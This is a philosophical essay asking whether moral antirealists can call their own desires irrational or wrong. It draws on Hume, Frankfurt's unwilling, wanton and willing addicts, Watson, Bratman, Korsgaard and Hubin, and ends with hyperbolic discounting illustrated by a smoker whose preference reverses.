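# Can a moral antirealist call their own desires irrational or wrong?

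## What moral antirealists deny, and what it means to condemn a desire

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, feels or wants. Philosophers call such truths stance-independent. Moral antirealists hold that there are no stance-independent moral truths.

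People judge their own desires. A smoker may call his craving stupid, and a man who hopes his brother's business will fail may call the hope shameful and try to get rid of it. Some realists think antirealists have no right to make such judgements, because a judgement needs a standard and antirealists recognise no moral standard beyond what people happen to value. Whether these realists are right depends on what antirealists deny and on what fault people find in a desire when they condemn it.

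### Stance-independence

In *Debate*, a forum post defending realism, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) contrasts two claims. The claim that the blogger has arms is true whatever anyone thinks. The claim that ice cream is tasty may be true for one person and not for another, and someone who dislikes ice cream has made no error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates both kinds of truth with a diamond. It would still consist of carbon if everybody believed otherwise, but if everybody thought it worth more than $1,000, it would be.

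A truth can involve minds without being stance-dependent. This matters for desires because a desire is a state of mind, and no desire could be wrong if nobody had it. Elizabeth Tropman, whom the encyclopedia cites, offers a more careful test of objectivity. A moral fact about something is objective unless it depends only on somebody's attitude to that thing, or on somebody's beliefs or attitudes about its moral status. A utilitarian who condemns a cruel wish because it leads to misery can pass this test. Misery is mental, but the utilitarian's verdict also depends on other things, such as how much misery the alternatives would cause.

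Antirealism is also distinct from relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a person or group. Someone who believed that different castes objectively have different duties would be both a relativist and a realist.

### How the antirealist families read one sentence

Suppose Ruth wants to humiliate a colleague, Colin, in front of their team, and she thinks, "My wish to humiliate him is wrong." A realist can say that this thought is simply true. Antirealists all deny that it is stance-independently true, meaning true whatever anyone's attitudes are, but they disagree about much else.

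Error theorists hold that Ruth is trying to state a stance-independent truth and failing, much as an atheist thinks that believers sincerely describe a god who does not exist. J. L. Mackie, who coined the name "error theory" in 1977, argued that moral claims purport to give people reasons independent of their desires and purposes, and that no such reasons exist. On this view, Ruth's sentence is untrue, but it does not follow that her wish is acceptable. "Not wrong" ordinarily suggests "permissible", but an error theorist rejects both "wrong" and "permissible" because each gives the wish a moral status. Error theorists disagree about what Ruth should do with the sentence. Fictionalists would let her keep using it, roughly as people talk about characters in a novel, while abolitionists would have her drop it.

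Expressivists deny that Ruth is describing anything when she calls her wish wrong. On A. J. Ayer's early version, to call stealing wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval, so Ruth is in effect expressing disapproval of her own wish. The best-known difficulty for expressivism is the Frege-Geach problem. Ruth can also think, "If my wish to humiliate him is wrong, then it is wrong to encourage my brother in the same wish." She expresses no disapproval in the "if" clause, yet from this thought and her judgment that her wish is wrong, she can validly conclude that it is wrong to encourage her brother in it. This seems to require that "wrong" mean the same in the judgment and in the "if" clause.

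In his quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn tries to show that expressivists can earn the right to talk this way, including saying "it is true that my wish is wrong". They can also accept "it would be wrong even if I thought it was fine". Blackburn explains such claims in *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such*, an essay on an argument by the philosopher Sharon Street, using the example of kicking dogs for fun. A person who imagines a situation where people approve of it still disapproves, because she responds with the feelings she has now. In the same way, Ruth can imagine a nastier version of herself who sees nothing wrong with her wish, and still condemn that wish.

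This complicates the definition of antirealism, because a quasi-realist is willing to say the same things a realist says. Critics ask what then separates the two. Part of Blackburn's answer is that he does not think people make their moral judgements because they have detected moral truths. He is denying a theory about where moral judgements come from, so Ruth can go on talking as she did before.

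Constructivists think that Ruth's sentence can be true, and that it is true if it follows from her own valuing. In Street's 2010 formula, which Schwartz and Velasco quote, a normative claim (a claim about what someone ought to do or believe, or has reason to) is true when the practical point of view entails it. Constructivists disagree about how much follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) contrasts Christine Korsgaard, who argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity in herself and others, with Street, who thinks that a person's reasons depend on the values they happen to start from. Ruth's wish would probably be wrong for anybody on Korsgaard's view, but on Street's view a person with different values might have no reason to give it up.

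Schwartz and Velasco doubt that the formula works even in easy cases. They argue that "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" follows neither from Ann's own point of view nor from that of an agent in general. If they are right, constructivists need a better account of what "follows" means before they can judge Ruth's case.

In its narrow sense, subjectivism is a view about meaning. On this view, when Ruth calls her wish wrong, she is reporting that she disapproves of it, and what she says is true if she does. The problem is that Ruth can then hardly be mistaken as long as she knows her own mind, and someone who answers "no, it isn't" is merely reporting a different attitude. An expressivist would say instead that Ruth voices her disapproval without reporting it, as someone voices pain by saying "ouch".

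One remedy is to idealize Ruth's responses, so that the wish is wrong if she would disapprove of it when fully informed and thinking clearly. But if the responses of one ideal observer determine what is wrong for everyone, Ruth may ask why a stranger's hypothetical disapproval should concern her. If each person's idealized self determines what is wrong for that person, the same act can be right relative to Ruth and wrong relative to Colin, and they have no way to resolve the difference.

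Subjectivism about reasons is the broader view that all of a person's reasons come from their own desires or values, either as they are or as they would be after some improvement. A subjectivist either interprets Ruth's sentence as the claim that her own concerns give her reason to be rid of the wish, or replaces it with that claim. Jurjako (2026), replying to Tanyi (2026) and other critics of his book on normative reasons, argues that reasons come from the improved desires, not the actual ones.

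### Morality and other reasons

Besides moral claims about what a person ought to do, people make claims about what is prudent, meaning good for oneself in the long run, and what is rational to believe on the evidence. A moral antirealist can be a realist about either. They might deny that Ruth's wish is wrong and still hold that someone bent on starving himself has a reason to eat, whatever he wants. Jaquet (2023) writes in *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory* that until recently most error theorists took a local position like this and were less sceptical of norms outside morality.

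This distinction matters for the charge that antirealists cannot call desires irrational. *Debate* lists people who know the relevant facts and want something pointless or harmful, such as a man who wants to eat a car, and treats each of them as rational if antirealism is true. That follows only if antirealism applies to all reasons, not just moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog tries to connect the two kinds of reason: if I have a reason to prevent my own suffering that does not depend on what I want, then suffering is bad, and its badness gives me a moral reason to prevent it. A local antirealist can reject the last step. Even if my pain gives me a reason to prevent it, this does not show that it gives you one, and a reason that concerns only the person who has it looks more like prudence than morality.

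The local position also faces an objection from the other direction. Fletcher (2017), in *Pain for the Moral Error Theory*, argues that prudential claims share the feature for which error theorists reject moral ones. In Mackie's terms, if I have reason to look after my health at seventy even though I do not care about it now, that reason is as independent of my desires as any moral reason would be. Jaquet defends local error theory by rejecting three arguments of this kind, one of which relies on the claim that prudential reasons are irreducibly normative, as moral reasons are supposed to be.

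An antirealist about all reasons faces a further difficulty with the advice that seems to come most naturally to antirealists, "respect your own deepest values." *Realism and Rationality* is an essay for the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to better reasoning, many of whose members call themselves antirealists. It argues that if there are no facts about what anyone should do, it does not follow that people should do what they want, or that they should do anything else. A thoroughgoing antirealist therefore has to explain what status the advice to respect your values has. An expressivist can say that it voices a commitment, and a constructivist can say that it spells out what valuing something already involves. An error theorist about all norms can describe the conflict between two of Ruth's attitudes, but cannot truthfully add that she ought to resolve it.

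### Hume's position

The most influential account of how a desire can be unreasonable is also among the narrowest. It comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. People reason about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and about causes and effects, which they learn from experience. Hume argues that neither kind of reasoning moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and without some such want he would have no use for the total. Hume concludes that reasoning cannot hold back a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that.

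Hume's other argument is that a passion cannot contradict the truth because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent anything and so cannot misrepresent anything. A man's anger, he thinks, no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

That leaves two senses in which a passion can be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not bring about the end. Even then, Hume adds, the judgement is, strictly speaking, unreasonable and not the passion. Where neither fault is present, the passion cannot be condemned as unreasonable. Hume says it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness.

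A less famous example in the same passage matters more for self-criticism. Hume says that it is also not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good to one's greater. On this view, a dieter who eats cake while agreeing that his health matters more does not act contrary to reason. Hume thinks that the dieter's conflict is between passions, some of which, such as kindness to children or a general appetite for what is good, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. When the calm passions prevail over the violent ones, Hume calls it strength of mind. That term praises a person's character but does not imply that the losing passion was irrational.

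Hume also thought that a passion ends as soon as we see the mistake behind it. If I long for a fruit because I expect it to taste excellent, and you convince me that it doesn't, I stop longing for it. But many desires persist after the mistake is corrected. A nervous flyer may know how rarely planes crash and still badly want to get off the plane. By Hume's test, this desire stops being unreasonable once it no longer rests on a false belief, though most people would say it is now more unreasonable than before.

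### Four charges against a desire

Ruth's wish to humiliate Colin can serve to separate four complaints that people run together when they call a desire irrational or wrong.

Perhaps she wants to humiliate Colin because she thinks he mocked her at a meeting, when he actually spoke up for her. Her desire then rests on a false belief, which is the first fault Hume describes. A moral antirealist can point this out as easily as anyone else, since what Colin said is an ordinary fact.

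Or she may be right about the meeting but want to humiliate him so that the others will respect her, when doing so would only make them think less of her. Her desire then defeats its own aim. This fault includes Hume's second, the choice of bad means, but is broader, because a desire can defeat itself without any error by the person who has it. An insomniac's strong wish to fall asleep, for example, can keep him awake even though he knows that it does.

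Now suppose that Ruth's facts are correct and the plan would work, but her wish conflicts with something she cares about more, not being a person who enjoys other people's shame. Hume would not call this conflict a failure of reason, but much of the antirealist's case depends on it.

Finally, suppose Ruth has no such scruple. She would enjoy the scene, she would never regret it, and nothing else she cares about would suffer. A friend might still tell her that humiliating people is not worth wanting, whatever she values.

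The first three complaints are internal criticism because they rely on a standard that Ruth already holds or is committed to by her beliefs and desires. Her friend's complaint is external criticism because Ruth need not hold the standard behind it. Antirealists can still make external criticisms in the sense that the friend can condemn Ruth's wish by the friend's own values, and a quasi-realist friend will add that "the wish is wrong" is true. Blackburn does much the same when he imagines a world in which people enjoy cruelty to animals and judges it nasty by the feelings he has as he imagines it. But this supports calling a desire wrong better than it supports calling it irrational. To call Ruth irrational is to say that she has failed by some standard that binds her own thinking, and the friend's dislike of cruelty is not obviously such a standard.

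Realists doubt that even internal criticism works without some further reason behind it. *Reasons and Moral Anti-Realism*, a later post by Bentham's Bulldog, argues that I have a reason to buy a ticket to Paris only if I have a reason to go there, and that merely deciding to go doesn't give me one. By the same argument, Ruth's concern for decency counts against her wish only if she has a reason to be concerned. A constructivist or a subjectivist will reply that the criticism has force for Ruth because she already cares about decency, and that her caring needs no further justification. This seems to me a fair account of how self-criticism feels, but it implies that the criticism has force only as long as she cares.

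### What makes one value higher in priority than another

The clash between a desire and something its owner values more is a fault only if "more" has a definite sense. Antirealists who speak of higher-priority values may have any of these in mind:

1. Stronger: the value moves the person more than the desire does. This is a poor fit for anyone who gives in to temptation, because the desire that won was, by this measure, the stronger one, and nothing is left to criticise.
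2. Higher-order: the value is a desire about the other desire, as when an addict wants not to want the drug. Why a desire should gain authority from having another desire as its object is not obvious.
3. More valued: the person holds one thing to be more worthwhile, which is different from being more drawn to it. People can be strongly drawn to gossip and think very little of it. An antirealist has to explain what holding something worthwhile amounts to without making it a belief in stance-independent worth.
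4. Wider in scope: the value governs more of the person's life, for instance a plan for the next ten years as against a whim for this evening. *Reasons and Moral Anti-Realism* contains the obvious retort, that someone who does not now care what happens to him in five years has made no mistake that an antirealist can identify.
5. Endorsed on reflection: the person would still side with the value, and against the desire, under improved conditions such as full information and clear thought. The same post raises the worry that there are many ways to improve a person's thinking, and that the outcome might depend on the order in which the person learned the facts.

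These measures can conflict. Suppose a medical student keeps skipping lectures to play the piano. The piano motivates him more than medicine does, but he wishes it didn't, he thinks medicine is the worthier occupation, and he has planned the next forty years around a medical career. Yet if he knew what a doctor's working life is like, he might well choose the piano. His desire to play is open to criticism by the second, third and fourth measures, but not by the first and last.

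Bentham's Bulldog objects that if all reasons come from what people care about, then a person who knows the facts and still wants to starve, or to eat a car, is not being foolish. Antirealists usually answer that he is being foolish, because he also cares about other things, and cares about some of them more.

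## The addict who wishes he did not want the drug

A man takes heroin most evenings and hates that he does. He knows what heroin is doing to him, and he is good at getting it, so his craving has neither of the faults Hume recognised, a false belief or badly chosen means. If an antirealist can say what is wrong with the craving, the explanation must be that it conflicts with something else in the man's mind.

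### Frankfurt's three addicts

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the example its standard form in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and people also have second-order desires, which are about their own desires. Frankfurt describes a physician who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to feel the urge to take the drug but does not want to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he can't.

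So the physician wants to have a desire without wanting it to move him to act. Frankfurt says that someone who does want a particular desire to move him to act has a second-order volition. The addicts in his essay share the same physiological condition, and none of them can resist the craving, but they differ in their second-order volitions.

The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. He tries everything he can think of and always fails. Frankfurt says that by taking sides, the addict makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws from the craving. He can therefore meaningfully complain that he takes the drug against his will, even though the craving is literally his.

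The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and he can reason well about how to get the drug. But he has no second-order volition, and he does not care whether he acts on the craving or the aversion. Frankfurt also classes animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks adults can be wanton some of the time.

The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving faded, he would do what he could to bring it back.

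Only the unwilling addict condemns his craving, and he doesn't need a moral fact to do so. He craves the drug, is averse to it, and wants to act on the aversion. An error theorist can accept all of these psychological facts. The addict's criticism is internal because he applies his own standard.

It is also rather weak as condemnation. Frankfurt allows in a footnote that second-order volitions can be capricious, need not come from a moral point of view, and are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. A smoker might decide on a whim that he would rather be moved by his taste for cigars than by his taste for cigarettes. He would then have the same relation to his desire for cigarettes as the unwilling addict has to his desire for heroin, but hardly anyone would say that he condemns it.

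An unwilling addict does not always object to the craving itself. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan, testing Frankfurt's account on her own years as a smoker, recalls that she did not mind wanting cigarettes. She minded the effects of smoking them, and would have been satisfied to quit and keep the desire if that had been just as easy. The addict who wishes he did not want the drug at all also objects to the desire itself, and might still object to it after he stops taking the drug.

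Charles Taylor describes something like this further complaint in another essay in Watson's anthology. A man who eats too much may object only to the consequences, because cake makes him fat, harms his health and keeps him from other things he would enjoy. In that case, he would welcome a harmless cake. Or he may find his condition degrading and long to be someone whose appetites follow his higher aspirations. Then giving in is itself part of what he objects to, much as a brave person objects to running away. An antirealist can appeal to either attitude, since both are the man's own, but the sense of degradation is much closer to what people mean when they call a craving bad.

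### Wanting and valuing

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objects that second-order volitions are themselves simply desires, so to add them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Suppose our heroin user wants his craving to lose, but on some nights also wants to be the reckless sort of person who gives in to it. He now has two conflicting second-order desires, and if a desire gains authority only from a higher one, he needs a third-order desire to choose between them. That desire would in turn need a fourth-order one to give it authority. A person might not even care which of his second-order desires won, just as the wanton addict does not care whether his craving or his aversion wins.

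Watson argues instead that valuing something differs from wanting it, whatever the order of the desire. A squash player who is losing humiliatingly longs to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. On Watson's description, he sees no value at all in doing this, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that a celibate life would be the most fulfilling for him, and he counts giving up sex as a real loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and he believes he loses nothing by abstaining. If his desire torments him, that gives him at most a reason to get rid of it, which he could do with a cold shower.

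Desires can differ from values because they have different sources. Hunger, anger and fear arise regardless of what a person thinks is good. So do some attitudes that sound like moral judgements. For example, a man brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may still be averse to it after he no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson counts this aversion as a desire, not a value, so an antirealist who follows him cannot identify a person's values just from the moral words the person uses.

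Watson thinks that Frankfurt also has the order backwards. People deciding what to do usually ask what is worth doing, rather than inspecting their desires and choosing which should move them. The unwilling addict judges that a sober life is better, and his second-order volition, wanting the craving not to move him, is a by-product of that judgment.

Antirealists still need to explain valuing without treating it as a belief in real worth, and Watson admits that a non-trivial account is hard to give. He suggests that a person's values are the ends and principles he would put forward, when calm and not deceiving himself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Most antirealists can read that as a description of a stance. An error theorist about all value has more difficulty, because on that view the addict's judgement that sobriety is better is untrue, and his only failure in giving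 in to the craving is that he does not act on that mistaken judgement.

Watson later conceded, in a 1987 essay, that people sometimes wholeheartedly pursue a course of action they do not judge best, without feeling overpowered. If so, judging something best is also different from standing behind it, and an account of valuing has to allow for both.

### Stopping the regress

Frankfurt anticipated this regress in 1971. He argued that when a person identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man is decisively committed to concentrating on his work and someone asks whether he wants to want to want this, he can properly reply that the question does not arise. Watson finds this arbitrary, since it shows only that the man has refused to consider further orders of desire. And if commitment gives a desire its rank, a person might as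 well commit himself directly to staying sober, without forming any desires about his desires.

Frankfurt replied in the late 1980s, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who has checked a sum may stop because he is confident that another check would give the same total. He could be wrong, but stopping there is not arbitrary. Similarly, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it believing that further inquiry would not change his mind. Frankfurt later explained wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, in which the person has no restless wish to change his stance towards the desire. This satisfaction is the absence of a disturbance and not another attitude, so it needs no endorsement. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that these replies end the regress but argues that they do not explain what makes someone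 a person.

Satisfaction is a problem for the antirealist because people can reach it in bad ways. After ten years of losing to his craving, an unwilling addict may be too tired to mind it any more. His restlessness has gone, but it would be strange to say that this gives his craving authority. In his later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) locates people's decisive motives in reason and love. That fits the addict who wants to be sober because he loves his daughter, since he doesn't need a higher-order desire to judge that she matters more than the heroin.

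In essays published from about 2000, the philosopher Michael Bratman offers a third source of rank, the self-governing policy, which is a standing intention about what to treat as a reason when deciding what to do. A recovering addict might have the policy of giving his cravings no weight. He will still have them, and he may still give in, but when he decides how to spend an evening he doesn't count "I want it" in favour of the drug. Bratman thinks such policies represent where a person stands because they help to organise the person's life over time. They connect tonight's decision to a resolution made in March and to plans for next year, and on a broadly Lockean view such connections are part of what makes someone the same person over time. The policy must also not conflict with the person's other self-governing policies. Its authority comes from this organising role, not from its position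 above other desires, so there is no regress.

A policy can organise a life around something foolish, though, and some people who detest their addiction have never kept to a policy for longer than a week. The three accounts can also disagree. For example, a man might take heroin every Saturday, have planned his weeks around it for years, and feel no wish to change, yet think on cool reflection that a life without heroin would be better. Watson's account gives him grounds for criticising his desire for heroin, but Bratman's policies and Frankfurt's wholeheartedness do not. An antirealist who tells him to respect what he values more has to say which account they are using.

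### The objection that he wanted the drug most

The discussion so far assumes that what the addict wants most can differ from what he does. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (first published in 1997), argues that followers of Hume cannot draw this distinction. She holds that a principle can guide people only if they can violate it. On her reading, Hume identifies a person's end with what he wants most, and what he wants most with whatever he actually pursues. If so, an addict who takes the drug wanted it most and took an effective means to it. He has not violated the principle that we should take the means to our ends, and nobody else could violate it either.

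Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares a principle of this sort to the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. The king boasts that even the sun obeys him, but he waits until evening to command a sunset. Hubin traces the problem to the doctrine of revealed preference, according to which preferring one thing to another just is choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. Nobody who thinks that reasons come from desires or values has to accept that doctrine. The alternative is easy to see if we give each of the addict's options two invented scores out of ten, one for how strongly it pulls him tonight and one for how worthwhile he thinks it is:

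| Option | Pull | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 9 | 2 |
| Stay sober | 4 | 8 |

A theory that considers only how strongly the addict's desires pull him gives no grounds for criticizing him, because he will always follow the stronger pull. If the theory also considers how much worth he sees in each option, it can explain why he takes the drug by the strength of the pull and still count this as a failure by his own standards. Watson would say that the squash player wants to hit his opponent but sees no worth in doing so.

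Warren Quinn, another critic whom Hubin discusses, imagines a man with a bizarre disposition to turn on any radio he sees to be off. Quinn cannot see how the disposition gives the man any reason to turn on radios, and Hubin agrees. People also fall asleep in meetings and lose their tempers with former spouses without valuing either. These cases suggest that the distinction between what we value, which gives us reasons, and what merely pulls at us, which does not, is more than a convenient stipulation. Quinn meant his example to embarrass theories that base reasons on desires, but it counts only against those that treat a desire as nothing more than a disposition to act.

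Korsgaard also argues that if the antirealist says the addict should do what he "really" wants and not what he is going to do, that is already a requirement of reason that his desires did not supply. She concludes that there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless some ends are required of us. Hubin replies with an analogy from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In Hart's theory, a statute is valid if it meets the tests in a society's most basic legal rule. People simply accept that basic rule, which is itself neither valid nor invalid, just as the standard metre bar in Paris is not itself an accurate or inaccurate metre. For Hubin, to say that an action is rationally advisable for the addict is to say that it serves what he values. Hubin thinks these values are likewise brute facts about the addict, and that it is a mistake to look for a further rule that authorises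 them.

Hubin acknowledges that "rationally advisable" in this sense describes only how an action looks from one person's evaluative standpoint, and does not settle what anyone ought to do all things considered. He says he would urge people whose basic values are those of the Nazis to act against their reasons in this sense. For the addict, the reply establishes that taking heroin is a bad choice by his own values, but it does not yet explain why being at odds with his own values is a failing.

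### Why the clash would be a fault

Niko Kolodny raised this doubt in its general form in *Why Be Rational?* (2005). He accepted that people criticise one another for incoherence, such as judging that they ought to do something without intending to do it, but questioned whether anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. On this line of doubt, if the addict is right that he ought to stay sober, his health and his daughter already give him reason to, and wanting a coherent mind adds no other. If he is wrong, being coherent would only lead him to act on his mistake. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* places John Broome among those with similar worries, and treats Joseph Raz's claim that instrumental rationality is a myth as a special case of them.

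Kolodny also explained why the charge of irrationality still feels forceful. When we tell the addict that he is being irrational, we point him to reasons that, from his own point of view, he seems to have. A realist can accept this explanation, since there may be real reasons behind the apparent ones. Antirealists about all reasons can't appeal to anything beyond the addict's point of view, so they need to explain why that point of view should count against his craving.

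Coherence alone cannot do this, because the addict can restore it by changing either side of the conflict. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason*, makes the general point with a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it. Reason surely does not require him to steal. At most, it requires him either to take the necessary means or to give up the end, and Finlay argues that it does not require even that. Likewise, an addict who wants harmony can stop taking heroin or stop thinking sobriety worthwhile. Greenspan describes a mild version of the second course. After several failed attempts to quit smoking while writing papers, she imagines deciding beforehand that she simply needs to smoke in order to write. This would remove the conflict, along with the prospect of stopping. If such a conflict were bad only because it is a conflict, this would be as good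 a solution as giving up cigarettes.

One reply is that some coherence is part of valuing. Watson remarks that if a supposed evaluation never inclined a person to act on it, this would count against its being his evaluation. Someone who says he values sobriety, but makes no effort even when it would be easy and feels nothing when he fails, is probably mistaken about what he values. Valuing sobriety already involves treating the craving as something to resist. The craving involves no judgment about sobriety, since desires, in Watson's phrase, are "mute on the question of what is good". The clash is therefore a failure by the standard of the value, but not by any standard set by the craving. This explains why the addict should resolve the clash by getting rid of the craving as long as he holds the value, which an appeal to harmony cannot explain. But valuing something requires only acting on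 it often enough, so a man who stays sober for a year and lapses on one bad night still values sobriety. His lapse falls short of what he values, but it remains unclear why a single lapse should be irrational and not just regrettable.

The other reply is simpler. The addict cares about not being divided. He wants to keep his promises to his daughter through the evening, and he feels ashamed when he doesn't. The criticism has as much force as his caring gives it. Finlay mentions a related idea, that everyone has a desire to take the means to their ends, which evolution might explain. Finlay also mentions the standard objection that any such desire would be contingent, whereas requirements of reason are not supposed to be. An antirealist can accept this contingency. But then "irrational" no longer names a failing to which every thinker is liable. It describes something that pains the unwilling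 addict, but it would be only a label for the wanton addict, who feels no such pain because he doesn't care about the state of his will.

The constitutive reply seems the better of the two because it explains which side of the conflict is at fault. It works only for people who value something, but Watson gives a reason to think that nearly everyone does. He remarks that nobody can disown all his values at once without losing his standpoint altogether.

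### Ambivalence

Frankfurt came to treat a divided will as a defect that a person should try to overcome. Feldman and Hazlett disagree in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, and their argument limits how far an antirealist can criticize desires for conflicting.

Feldman and Hazlett define ambivalence as wanting something, wanting its opposite, and not judging either to be better. A recovering addict who still craves the drug is not ambivalent in their sense, because he has judged that it would be best not to take it. Their main example is someone who both wants and does not want to have a child. She would love to raise one, but she also values her freedom and worries about the life a child would have, and she has good reasons on both sides. Feldman and Hazlett argue that the same thing can be good in one respect and bad in another, and that it is fitting to desire whatever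 is good in some respect, so it can be fitting to want both. Someone who wanted a child and felt no pull the other way would be missing something. They present this as a claim about what is good that antirealists can accept as readily as realists.

It can also be reasonable to leave the conflict unresolved. The options may seem equally good, impossible to compare, or too complicated to judge, or the choice might change the values a person would use to judge it. People who force a decision may turn an ordinary inner conflict into a struggle against a desire they have disowned, which can feel worse, or they may betray something they care about. Frankfurt granted that it is sometimes reasonable to have conflicting desires, but held that this is never desirable for its own sake.

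If Feldman and Hazlett are right, neither having conflicting desires nor craving the drug makes the unwilling addict irrational. His craving becomes open to criticism by his own standards when he has judged it not worth following and follows it anyway. But an addict may not have reached that judgement. Suppose heroin dulls his chronic pain and gives him the only company he has, but has lost him his mornings and his daughter's trust. He may value both what he gains and what he loses, and be unable to say which matters more. Neither value then has higher priority, so an antirealist who tells him to respect his priorities does not help him decide.

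### Whether real addicts fit

Frankfurt invented his addicts to make a point about the will, and researchers have since questioned whether real addicts resemble them. Burdman's *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction* starts with an episode in Buenos Aires in February 2022, when cocaine containing traces of carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid, killed 24 people and put another 70 in hospital in critical condition. Three survivors had to return to hospital the day after their discharge because they had used leftovers from the same batch.

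Burdman points out that addicts generally control when and where they use, and that in experiments and in clinics they can often abstain if the incentives are right. Their cravings need not be especially intense either, since addicts asked to rate them rarely choose the top of the scale. In his view, addictive desires are distinctive because they are recalcitrant, meaning that they survive the things that normally weaken a desire. He contrasts them with the desires of Emilio, who loved hunting as a boy, came to think it wrong, and gradually lost the urge to hunt. The addict's judgement also changes, as does his experience of what the drug does, but his desire for it keeps returning.

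Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, has argued that this frequency matters because self-control has a small failure rate that adds up, so a person can be able to resist each craving and still be very likely to relapse. Suppose that a man has five cravings a day and a 98% chance of resisting each one. If the cravings are independent of one another, his chance of getting through a 30-day month without a lapse is about 5%. On this account, the unwilling addict's desire to stay sober is stronger on most evenings, whereas Frankfurt imagined him as a helpless bystander to an overwhelming force. That makes internal criticism of each lapse fairer, because he could have resisted, but much less useful, because he already agrees with it and still has the craving.

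Many real addicts are also less clear-headed than Frankfurt's. Hanna Pickard has written about denial in addiction, and Burdman allows that something like it may have played a part in Buenos Aires. Police there recorded a user asking for a share of the drug and predicting that it would cause no problem this time, even though he had heard that two acquaintances had ended up in hospital. A desire that rests on a belief like that has one of the faults Hume himself recognised, so a critic can object to it without mentioning values. An addict may also change type within a day. He may condemn the drug in the morning, tell himself at six o'clock that one more time won't matter, and at nine not question his desire.

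Pickard also argues that many cases of addiction make no sense unless we recognise what drugs are worth to the people who take them. She notes that besides the relief and pleasure drugs bring, being an addict can provide a sense of self and a social identity. Someone who values the drug in this way may be ambivalent, like the man with chronic pain, and if he values it enough, he begins to resemble the third of Frankfurt's addicts.

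### The willing addict

The willing addict feels the same pulls as before, but his scores for worth are swapped, so heroin gets 8 and sobriety gets 2. He now does what he thinks worthwhile. He also wants his craving to move him, and for years he may have had a policy of treating that craving as a good reason to stay in. He has no defect on Frankfurt's, Watson's or Bratman's account.

An antirealist can still ask whether an apparently willing addict really is willing. Greenspan notes that a smoker may become content by blocking out facts about the bad side of smoking. Watson observes that some desires influence a person's judgement for as long as they last, so a man who praises heroin only while he craves it has not shown that he values it. The craving may also conflict with the addict's other ends. Hubin gives the example of Amelia, who values a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother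 for its own sake. She can never achieve it, but she keeps putting effort into it that her other ends need. By the standard of those other ends, she would do better to stop wanting it. A willing addict who also wants to see his grandchildren grow up may be in the same position. He might also change his mind if he knew more or thought more clearly, though whether what he would then want has any authority over him is a separate dispute.

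But suppose he passes all these tests. He knows the medical facts, he says the same thing on a sober morning as at night, and he has given up nothing he cares about more. His daughter may still think he is wasting his life. She can condemn his craving by her own values, as Ruth's friend condemned the wish to humiliate Colin. He can understand her and grant that he has hurt her. But unless he already cares about that more than about the heroin, she cannot show that the craving is a mistake by his own standards.

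## The smoker whose preference reverses when the cigarette is near

The unwilling addict craves the drug and condemns the craving at the same time. People can also want something on Monday and the opposite on Friday without feeling torn on either day. Suppose Marta, a smoker, sincerely decides on the first of the month not to smoke at a party on the eleventh. When a friend offers her a cigarette at the party, she would rather smoke it than refuse. The next morning she wishes she had refused.

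Someone who wanted a dog last year and wants a cat now has made no mistake. An antirealist who thinks Marta's desire to smoke at the party is open to criticism has to say how it differs from the wish for a cat. They also have to say why she should judge that desire by her earlier resolution, since at the party she could just as well find the resolution priggish.

### How a preference can reverse by itself

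People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. The standard assumption in economics is that discounting is exponential, so that each day of waiting removes the same fraction of the value. George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, has argued since the 1970s that people and other animals discount along a hyperbola instead. The usual formula, which the psychologist James Mazur proposed, is

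V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k measures how impatient the person is, and V is what the reward is worth to them now. Let k be 1 per day, and let Marta choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes three days after it. The 50 stands for the cigarette and the 100 for whatever she gains by refusing it.

| Time before the smaller reward | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
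|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Five days | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| Two days | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| One day | 25 | 20 |
| None | 50 | 25 |

Ten days before the party, Marta prefers the larger reward. Two days before it, she values the two rewards equally, and from then on she prefers the smaller one. She has learned nothing new. The extra three days matter less when they come on top of a long wait. They raise the divisor from 11 to 14 when the party is ten days off, but from 1 to 4 when the cigarette is in front of her.

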